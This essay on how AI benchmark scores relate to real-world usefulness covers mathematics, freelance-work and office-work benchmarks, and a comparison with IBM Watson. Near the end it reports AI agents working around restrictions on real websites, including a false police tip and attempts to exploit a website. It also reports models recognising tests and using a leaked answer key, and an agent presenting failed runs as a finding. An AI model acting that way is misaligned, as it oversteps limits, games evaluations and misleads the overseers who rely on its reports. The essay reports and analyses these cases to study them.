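Later in the year METR spent 11 weeks investigating the question at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about 15 staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent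 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took METR's figures as a sign that AI research was accelerating much sooner than the group had expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%. As a result, they predicted that AI research would be automated sooner than they had previously thought.

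Google DeepMind also credits AI with speeding up its work. In November 2026 its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This was only an interview remark, whereas METR examined internal performance data at Anthropic.

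METR's estimate measures progress largely by benchmarks whose tasks, like those in SWE-bench, have clear answers. This is a weakness because models may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to grade. An AI company could find out more by giving some of its teams the newest model and others the previous one, as METR did in its pilot, and comparing what the teams had finished after several months.

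## Mathematics benchmarks and open problems

Unlike software, which can pass all its tests and still contain mistakes, a complete mathematical proof has none, and a computer can check it line by line. Mathematics is also the clearest case in which real results followed a rising benchmark score. In little more than a year, AI models went from failing almost every problem in the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, to solving almost all of them. During the same period, they began to settle questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades.

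### FrontierMath and its hardest tier

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024, with funding from OpenAI and, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), help from more than 70 mathematicians. The first three tiers contain about 300 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes a first-hand account of writing problems for the benchmark, reports that models solved 2% of them at first. People generally expected the test to remain difficult for models for years, but scores reached 10–25% within months.

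Epoch AI responded with Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. A mathematician might give one to a collaborator or an exceptionally gifted graduate student. Each answer has to be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more, so a program can mark it instantly and a lucky guess is practically impossible. But the program doesn't check the reasoning, and the format excludes questions that ask for a proof.

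Epoch AI designed the tier to show when AI could do work of this difficulty, and thought some of the problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades" (as quoted in *AI co-mathematician*, 2026). The best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

| System | Tier 4 score |
| --- | --- |
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% |
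| GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| AI co-mathematician, an agent system, May 2026 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 (revised tier) | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 (revised tier) | 87.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (revised tier) | 97.6% |

The last three scores, which the software company Vellum reproduces from OpenAI's announcement, are for a revised version of the tier and aren't strictly comparable with the others. They are consistent with a set of 41 problems, of which Astra missed one. QbitAI reported that Astra solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

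OpenAI's funding gave it access to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept back. The difference could be chance, but a model that had memorised the answers would have done better on the first group.

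### The unit distance problem

The person who writes a Tier 4 problem already knows the answer, but nobody knew the answer to the unit distance problem. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, at most, can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a flat surface.

A square grid is a good start. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, a point in the middle has four others at unit distance. If the grid shrinks until neighbours are a fifth of a unit apart, it has twelve, because a move of five steps along a row covers the same distance as three steps across and four up. Grids with a more carefully chosen spacing do better still, and for large *n* the number of pairs reaches about

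*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

where *c* is a constant. The exponent creeps down towards 1 as *n* increases, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat this kind of growth.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The model had to show that for every value of *c*, some arrangement of points beats the formula. A benchmark problem is known to have an answer, and somebody has already found a way to reach it. With the conjecture, the model could have spent all its effort trying to prove a false statement.

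Checking the result was also much harder than comparing two numbers, because experts had to read an 18-page disproof. A later project translated the disproof into Lean, a programming language for proofs, which took 1.2 million lines of code, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Lean accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, axioms or results it has already checked. The 18-page version could cite a deep theorem without proving it, but Lean's library did not contain that theorem, so the Lean version had to prove it from the beginning.

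### Open problems solved in 2026

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. In the six months to early December, AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the top 100, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

The number of mentions measures how famous a problem is, not how difficult, and AI companies had gone after the famous ones, so 32 in 100 is not a success rate for open problems in general. Still, a different list seems unlikely to explain such a jump. AI was also not mainly finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. They made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the results people had obtained over the previous decade.

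A release by OpenAI on 6 October gives a better idea of the success rate. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372. OpenAI classed 63% of these as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems it tried.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits the error in a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

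According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Claude worked with Alpöge, who guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. FrontierMath tests models without such guidance, so its scores could not have shown how much an expert and a model would achieve together.

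### What sceptics expected

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (May 2026) argues that benchmarks such as FrontierMath may not measure mathematical reasoning, since a model can reach a correct final answer through memorisation or shortcuts. The paper appeared in the same month as the unit distance result. Its criticism of scores as evidence is fair, but a proof that experts or Lean have accepted can't rest on a faulty shortcut.

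Other sceptics doubted that early AI solutions of open problems meant very much. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, objected that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. He also argued that many Erdős problems were obscure and easy to solve with known techniques. He now accepts that this criticism does not apply to the unit distance problem and at least two others, and calls their solution "a watershed moment".

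Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, raised a more lasting concern, that companies announce their successes and not their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", and they built a benchmark that counts failed attempts too. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, favouring those that seemed most difficult and interesting. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean.

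A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, the model that scored 97.6% on Tier 4, solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and four other models solved none. The benchmark also tests the ability to write a proof in Lean, which may take far more work than finding the proof, so 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 between them, many in OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

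The rise in Tier 4 scores was a good sign that AI would soon solve important open problems, but the scores were a very poor estimate of how many. The mathematician Daniel Litt had made a similar forecast in an interview that Epoch AI titled *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, where "jagged" means strong on some problems and weak on others. His baseline for the hardest problems AI could solve was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and it was soon out of date.

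### Why the ability carried over

Tier 4 resembled the work it was meant to represent. Researchers wrote its problems, which were the kind they might work on themselves. A model receives a research problem as a precise written statement, just as it receives a test question, whereas a patient with a stomach ache provides no such statement. Using a model for mathematics also doesn't depend on a hospital installing the system or a nurse taking photographs, and a proof is correct whether or not anyone acts on it.

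A mathematician can also check a result without trusting the model. In July 2026 Alpöge published a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when a set of polynomial equations can be reversed. Anyone with a computer algebra program can test it by substituting numbers and multiplying out the terms. The proof assistant Lean can check long proofs. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the intended problem, but it is usually much shorter than the proof.

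A low success rate is acceptable when solutions can be checked reliably and failures do no harm. Epoch AI spent about $20,000 on Astra's official run and got two solutions, or $10,000 each. The 66 failures used money and computer time but harmed nobody. A doctor can't try 34 treatments on a patient to find one that works, because the failed ones could harm the patient.

Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes how little effort it now takes to try an open problem. A person gives a model a link to the problem, perhaps with some encouragement, and waits an hour or two. Mistakes are also easier to undo than in a clinic. Leech and colleagues reported that, within days of its October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Only 42% of the 372 results came with a complete proof in Lean, so mathematicians still had to check the rest.

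### Do solved problems measure progress in mathematics?

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao was one of them. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The medallists accepted that AI could solve important open problems. They objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark, arguing that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of "conceptual understanding and insight". Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that they feared the "mass production" of proofs would damage the human culture of mathematics.

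The people in this dispute agree on what the models can do. They disagree about construct validity, which is whether the number of solved problems measures what it is meant to measure. The number is a very good measure of the ability to settle open questions. It was also a reasonable measure of progress in human understanding while people did all the work, since they could seldom solve a famous problem without learning something new and explaining it to others. It is less reliable for that purpose now that a machine can produce a proof without the explanation.

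The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet know why.

Other AI proofs have taught mathematicians something. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite techniques, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found it in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two unrelated problems.

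Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. On this view, a verified proof that nobody understands is still a useful tool. In the same article, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, argues that universities and journals rewarded the number of results long before AI companies did. That is a good criticism of the profession, but it supports the medallists' claim that counting results is a poor measure.

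Few mathematical questions lead to new ideas, and AI is using those up. Anyone can invent others, such as the value of some remote digit of pi, so mathematics can never run out of problems. Tao (2026) compares giving the medallists that answer to telling a country short of drinking water that it is surrounded by sea.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the harsher criticism of OpenAI but shares some of the concern about understanding. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He expects uses to come once mathematicians understand the ideas in them, unless people leave that work to AI as well.

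Tests can assess some of what the medallists value. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the First Proof project, whose contributors supply problems they have solved in their own research but never published. In its second round, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 proofs by four AI systems without knowing which system had written each one. They judged correctness, novelty, clarity and the accuracy of citations. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. These judgements are subjective, and referees must repeat the work for every new model.

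## Frontier models in 2026 on tests built from paid work

Several groups have built benchmarks that give AI agents work people do for money. A computer can't check this kind of work the way it checks a proof, because a client has to decide whether, for example, an animated advertisement is good enough to pay for. Most of the benchmarks therefore use human experts to compare the results with a professional's.

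### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the freelancing website Upwork. The team recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One brief is for a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, delivered as a 3D model and a set of realistic pictures. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

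An agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people then compare it with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The score is the share of projects that pass. The team had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects, a score of 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value. Across all the agents, judges found nearly half of the work poor in quality and more than a third incomplete. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

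| Reported | System | Score | Projects passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% | about 50 each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% | 99 |

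The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November ones from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The test conditions also improved. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July an agent had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised its drafts. The original 2.5% may therefore have understated what 2025 models could do. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after the organisers added software and extended the time limit, so most of the later rise probably came from better models.

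The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more to run. If every attempt used the full $150, each acceptable result would cost a client about $950 at a success rate of 15.8%, and about $360 at 41.3%. Both figures exceed the freelancers' median fee of $200. Many attempts cost less than the limit, but the figures also exclude the time spent finding the failures.

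### How reliable the judging is

Two judges gave the same verdict 94.4% of the time in the 2025 tests, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because almost every project failed. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. High agreement is harder to reach by chance now that the best model passes two projects in five. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

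Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent until its pass rate on four older systems matched the human judges' 3.3%. On newer models, the agent passed more than twice as many projects as the human judges did. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so the rankings were more reliable than the scores, as with ImageNet.

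An automatic judge can miss flaws in a 3D design. One brief asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which AI agents still do badly.

### GDPval and other tests of office work

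OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of occupations. Its designers started with the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each, or 1,320 in total. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quotation from a spreadsheet. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field reports on an insurance claim.

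Experts then compare a professional's work with the model's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, according to Brand and Burnham, so the experts preferred the professional's work about a quarter of the time.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average time for a professional | How it scores work | Best score, February 2026 |
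| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 real freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | People compare it with a professional's | 4% |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks written by experts, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | People compare it with a professional's | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | A language model checks it against a list of facts | 30% |

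All three are presented as tests of economically valuable work, yet the best scores on them ranged from 4% to 74% in the same month. Models were much better with text than with pictures and sound, which explains part of the gap. Length explains less of the gap than one might expect, since models on the Remote Labor Index did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

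A GDPval score also counts all losses the same. The expert may have preferred the professional's report because it was slightly clearer or because the model's contained an error that would have lost the company a customer. Some tasks have also become easier with time. About 5% are set at a date that has now passed, including an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model with internet access can look up what happened.

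In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to get AI to do his job, and it failed every task he gave it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* argues that the GDPval benchmark is a poor early sign of when AI will automate jobs, because models overtook people on it soon after its release.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They think it is a mistake to choose occupations by their share of the economy, because many tasks are not worth the price of a frontier model. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx in November, although it did badly at software engineering. Fable 5.2 led another set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in the same month, so which model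 ranks first depends partly on whose work the test represents.

### One number, and one office

Epoch AI tries to get round this by merging many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that each model has an overall ability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is then

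1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the known results at once. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through models that have been tested on both benchmarks, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met. The index can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate, but it can measure whether a model asks a sensible question before starting only if at least one of the benchmarks does.

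Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's offices. None of the six met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests built from paid work, including planning research and designing graphics. Staff grade the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. In October the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

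A casual reader could have missed GPT-6 Astra's worst mistake. It ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's house style but made one chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

The 65% figure somewhat understates how useful the models are, because Hong and colleagues remove tasks that AI can already do. They dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The tasks also come from one small research organisation, but its staff know exactly what they need. A company considering buying a model could learn more from a similar test of its own than from another point on the index.

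### What an employer still has to do

The Remote Labor Index and GDPval give the model everything it needs in the instructions. The freelancers who supplied the briefs had already finished the work, so they knew which files and details mattered. A real client may ask for something "more modern" and work out what that means only after seeing a draft. None of the three benchmarks in the table lets the model ask a question or respond to a comment. APEX-Agents is a little closer to ordinary office work because the model has to find the relevant files among duplicates and unfinished projects.

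Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires contact with a client, such as tutoring, and work that requires a team, such as project management. They also excluded jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a shop's position in search results, where a worker may wait months to see whether the changes succeeded and then have to fix them if they didn't. The final index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so even a score of 100% would not show that AI could do the work in the other 41.

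Checking the AI's work also takes time. Suppose a task takes a person *h* hours, a model does it acceptably with probability *p*, and a person spends *c* hours checking the result, then does the whole task by hand if it fails. The average time with AI is *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*, which is less than *h* whenever *c* is less than *ph*. For a seven-hour GDPval task with a 74% success rate, AI saves time if checking takes less than about 5.2 hours. For a typical 11.5-hour freelance project, at Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3%, the limit is about 4.7 hours.

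So a model that fails more than half the time can still be worth using, even if checking is slow. But the calculation overstates the benefit of using AI because it leaves out faults that the checker misses. The judges of the Remote Labor Index took an average of 11.4 minutes per project, but they had a professional's version to compare it with. A client has no such version, so a mistake like GPT-6 Astra's false finding might reach the final report.

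The best scores also take time and money to produce. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach the top of the Artificial Analysis index. That speed is fine for a report due tomorrow but useless during a phone call with a customer. The French trade publication LeMagIT found the model worthwhile only at its high-effort setting (*Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher*, 2026), so a firm that chooses a cheaper setting should not expect 41.3%.

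Speed is improving, though. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task in simulations. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

Few studies connect any of these scores to the results of the firms that buy the models. Chen and Stratton's study comes closest, finding that slow code review limited the gains from faster coding. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) suggest starting with a manager's questions: whether the tool saves staff time or creates work for them to redo, whether employees lose skills they still need, and who takes the blame when the tool is wrong. A manager can't answer these from a benchmark score, and the answers will differ between firms that use the same model.

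### Unintended actions on real websites

Most benchmarks grade the finished work without checking how the agent produced it. An agent's methods matter more once it can act on the internet. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

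In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* has a November entry on another incident, in which AI agents tried to exploit weaknesses in Epoch AI's website during somebody else's test.

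Persistence usually raises a benchmark score, because an agent that finds another way past a broken link completes more tasks than one that gives up. But persistence is a fault when the obstacle is a rule. If a test is scored only on completed tasks, an agent gets the same credit for getting around a rule as for getting around a broken link.

### When a model recognises the test

A test of an agent's conduct has a further weakness if the agent can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. The model inferred from the oddly specific questions that they probably came from a benchmark. It then identified the benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

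Models do not always mention such suspicions. Anthropic's researchers translated a model's internal activity into words and found signs that it recognized a test in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The problem is probably growing, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reported more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated.

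Recognising a test does not matter unless it changes what the model does. OpenAI and the research group Apollo found evidence that it can. When they suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, it took more covert actions, and when they introduced such reasoning, it took fewer. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the "evaluation differential" as the rate of some behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use:

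ED = *P*(test) − *P*(use)

In their hypothetical example, a model schemes against its users in 5% of tests, well under a safety limit of 10%. If that rate is 20 percentage points lower than the rate in actual use, the model schemes 25% of the time in use. Running the same test a thousand more times would only make the 5% estimate more precise. To detect the gap, an evaluator has to compare the model's behaviour in settings that look like tests with its behaviour in settings that look like ordinary work.

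Evaluation awareness undermines claims about safety more than claims about ability. If Fable 5.2 can design an acceptable ring for the Remote Labor Index, it can presumably design one for a jeweller, but a model that never deceives anyone in a test might still deceive people elsewhere. Evaluation awareness can also inflate ability scores, as the BrowseComp case shows, but evaluators can prevent what happened there by keeping the answers off the internet. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private.

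### Watson and the models of 2026

| | Watson | Frontier models in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System tested and system sold | The quiz system chose its own answers; doctors supplied the cancer product's recommendations | Usually the same model, with different tools, settings and safeguards |
| Trying it before buying | A hospital had to organise its own study | A firm can test a model on its own work within days |
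| Range of work | Separate products, each with its own training | One model attempts tasks from dozens of occupations |
| Users | 230 hospitals for the cancer and genetics products in 2018 | More than a billion people use AI |
| Revenue | Nearly $1 billion a year for all of Watson Health in 2021 | $17 billion for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 |

The tested system matches the product much more closely than it did for Watson, but not exactly. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 with safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can use the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5.2. These safeguards can affect ordinary work. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which tests agents on business software, the entry for Fable 5.1 combines two models, because Opus 5 completes the steps that Fable 5.1's safety filters block.

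Buyers are also in a far better position than Watson's were. Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen tested Watson against its own oncologists and turned it down, but most hospitals had no such evidence when they signed. Hong published results for Fable 5.2 eight days after the model's release, and anyone with a few tasks and a modest budget can run a similar test.

User numbers and revenue should be interpreted more carefully, since IBM also quoted the number of hospitals that used its products. Anthropic's revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Much of this revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use and can stop at any time, which makes it better evidence of usefulness than a hospital's long contract. Anthropic was still unprofitable, with an operating loss of $567 million that quarter.

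One argument for seeing Watson as a fair warning is that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index gather the information a task requires into tidy instructions before the model sees it. Watson did well when a clue contained everything it needed, but badly when the facts were scattered through a patient's record. When Epoch AI left models to gather the information themselves, all of them fell short, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

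Anthropic, like IBM, had a commercial incentive, and it published the 41.3% at the launch of the product it was selling. The figure depends on a judging rule that outsiders designed, which IBM's concordance studies lacked, but no trial has followed businesses to test whether a higher score on the index leads to better results. Anthropic's engineers, who know Claude better than any customer does, took two months to notice and report the false tip that had been sent to the police. Similarly, IBM's specialists found unsafe cancer recommendations after its product had gone on sale.

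Watson never had a good score on the work it was sold to do. Its medical version got most of its exam questions wrong, and hospitals bought a cancer product whose reputation came from a quiz show win. Claims about today's models rest on tests of recognisable jobs, and the weaknesses of those tests are mostly public. People already use some of the models' work, including code at Anthropic and proofs that mathematicians have checked. Doctors had to train Watson for Oncology on each cancer separately, whereas a single new model roughly doubled the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which covers work ranging from architecture to audio.

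Watson is therefore a poor analogy for whether the products do useful work, but a better guide to claims that a model can take over a job unchecked, especially where mistakes are hard to see. A client can tell in a minute that an advertisement looks wrong. By contrast, Holmes and colleagues discuss a railway operator that wants AI to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. If the software passes over the best candidates, the company never finds out how well they would have done.

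## What the cases share and where they differ

A high benchmark score leads to a benefit only if the system also copes with real cases, helps the people who use it and improves the outcome. The condition that failed was different in almost every example.

| Case | What the test measured | Was the tested system the one in use? | Where the chain broke | How soon anyone found out | Did the gap close? |
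| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watson for Oncology | Answering quiz clues | No | Between quiz clues and cancer patients | About three years after sales began | No, IBM withdrew it |
| MD Anderson's Advisor | Agreement with the hospital's own doctors | Yes, in a pilot | Reading treatment histories | Within four years, before general use | Not for this system, though language models now read notes better |
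| Google's eye screening | Grading clear photographs | Yes | Blurred photographs and slow connections | In the first study of clinics | Probably narrowed |
| CheXNet for chest X-rays | Finding pneumonia in one source's X-rays | Research model only | Moving to other hospitals | About a year | Unknown |
| Chatbots for the public | Answering complete exam questions | Yes | Between the model and its users | About two years after the first passing scores | Unclear |
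| AI Consult in Nairobi | Medical knowledge | Yes | Between better decisions and healthier patients | Within two years | Unclear |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing tests on small bug fixes | Usually | Faulty and memorised tasks, then slow review | Within 18 months | Partly |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | Exact answers to research-style problems | Broadly | Nowhere, though scores far exceeded the success rate on open problems | Within weeks | Not applicable |
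| Remote Labor Index and GDPval | Paid work from a complete brief | Nearly | Gathering information and checking results | Within days of a new model | Still open |

None of the four common explanations for gaps between benchmark results and real-world performance fits every case. These explanations are that the test measured a different ability from the one the work required, that the product was not the system tested, that users and workplaces changed the result, and that sellers and buyers had reasons not to find out whether the product worked.

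### A test of a different ability

Watson's Jeopardy! win is the clearest example of a test that measured the wrong ability, because finding a fact in a document has little to do with choosing between two cancer treatments. Medical exams have a milder version of the same fault, since their questions already include symptoms that a worried person may forget to mention.

Medical benchmarks may be especially prone to this. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's research centre, reviews about 100 critical studies of benchmarks. It cites Blagec and colleagues, who compared clinical benchmarks with the tasks doctors wanted AI to help with. Most of the benchmarks did not match the doctors' needs, and the tasks doctors most urgently wanted help with had no benchmark at all.

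Google's eye system counts against this as a general explanation. Its test closely matched the job it later did, and it stayed accurate in Thailand, but the clinics still had trouble using it. Mathematics is a different kind of counterexample. FrontierMath accepts only a final answer, so it never tested whether a model could write a proof, but models that did well on it still went on to produce proofs that experts accepted.

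A mismatch between the test and the job therefore does harm only if the job requires something that the test leaves out and the system can't do. Buyers couldn't have predicted from the test scores that language models would be able to write proofs, or that Watson would be unable to piece together a patient's history.

### A different system

Only Watson for Oncology fully fits the explanation that the product differed from the system tested. The software that won *Jeopardy!* did not choose the treatments, so no improvement to the quiz would have made it a better guide to the product. The eye clinics, the Oxford volunteers and the Kenyan clinical officers each used essentially the system that had done well in tests, but got less from it than its scores suggested.

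Today's chatbot rankings have a weaker form of the problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that on Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking, nothing guarantees that the version with the published score is the one customers can buy. But this is a much smaller risk for a customer who can try the product for an afternoon than it was for a hospital in 2014.

### Users and workplaces

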